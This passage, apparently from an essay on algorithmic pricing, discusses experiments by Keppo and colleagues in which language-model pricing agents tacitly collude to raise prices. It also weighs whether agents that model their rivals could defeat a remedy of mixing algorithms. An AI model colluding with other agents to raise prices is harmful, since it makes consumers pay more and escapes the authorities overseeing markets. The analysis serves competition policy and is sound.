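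Keppo and colleagues set mechanism aside for a different reason. Their experiments do not identify how language models come to collude, and were not designed to. High prices harm consumers whatever produces them, and even with human executives, authorities cannot verify whether they coordinate by reasoning or by habit. Enforcement therefore targets "conduct, not cognition". This position is sound for deciding whether consumers are paying too much.

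Whether agents model their opponents also matters for choosing a remedy. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities encourage firms to use different algorithms, because prices stayed low when language models faced Q-learners. If the agents follow fixed, incompatible rules, this remedy could last until someone retrains them. If they model their opponents, they might learn within a few dozen periods how an unfamiliar rival reacts, and prices could rise again without any change to the software.
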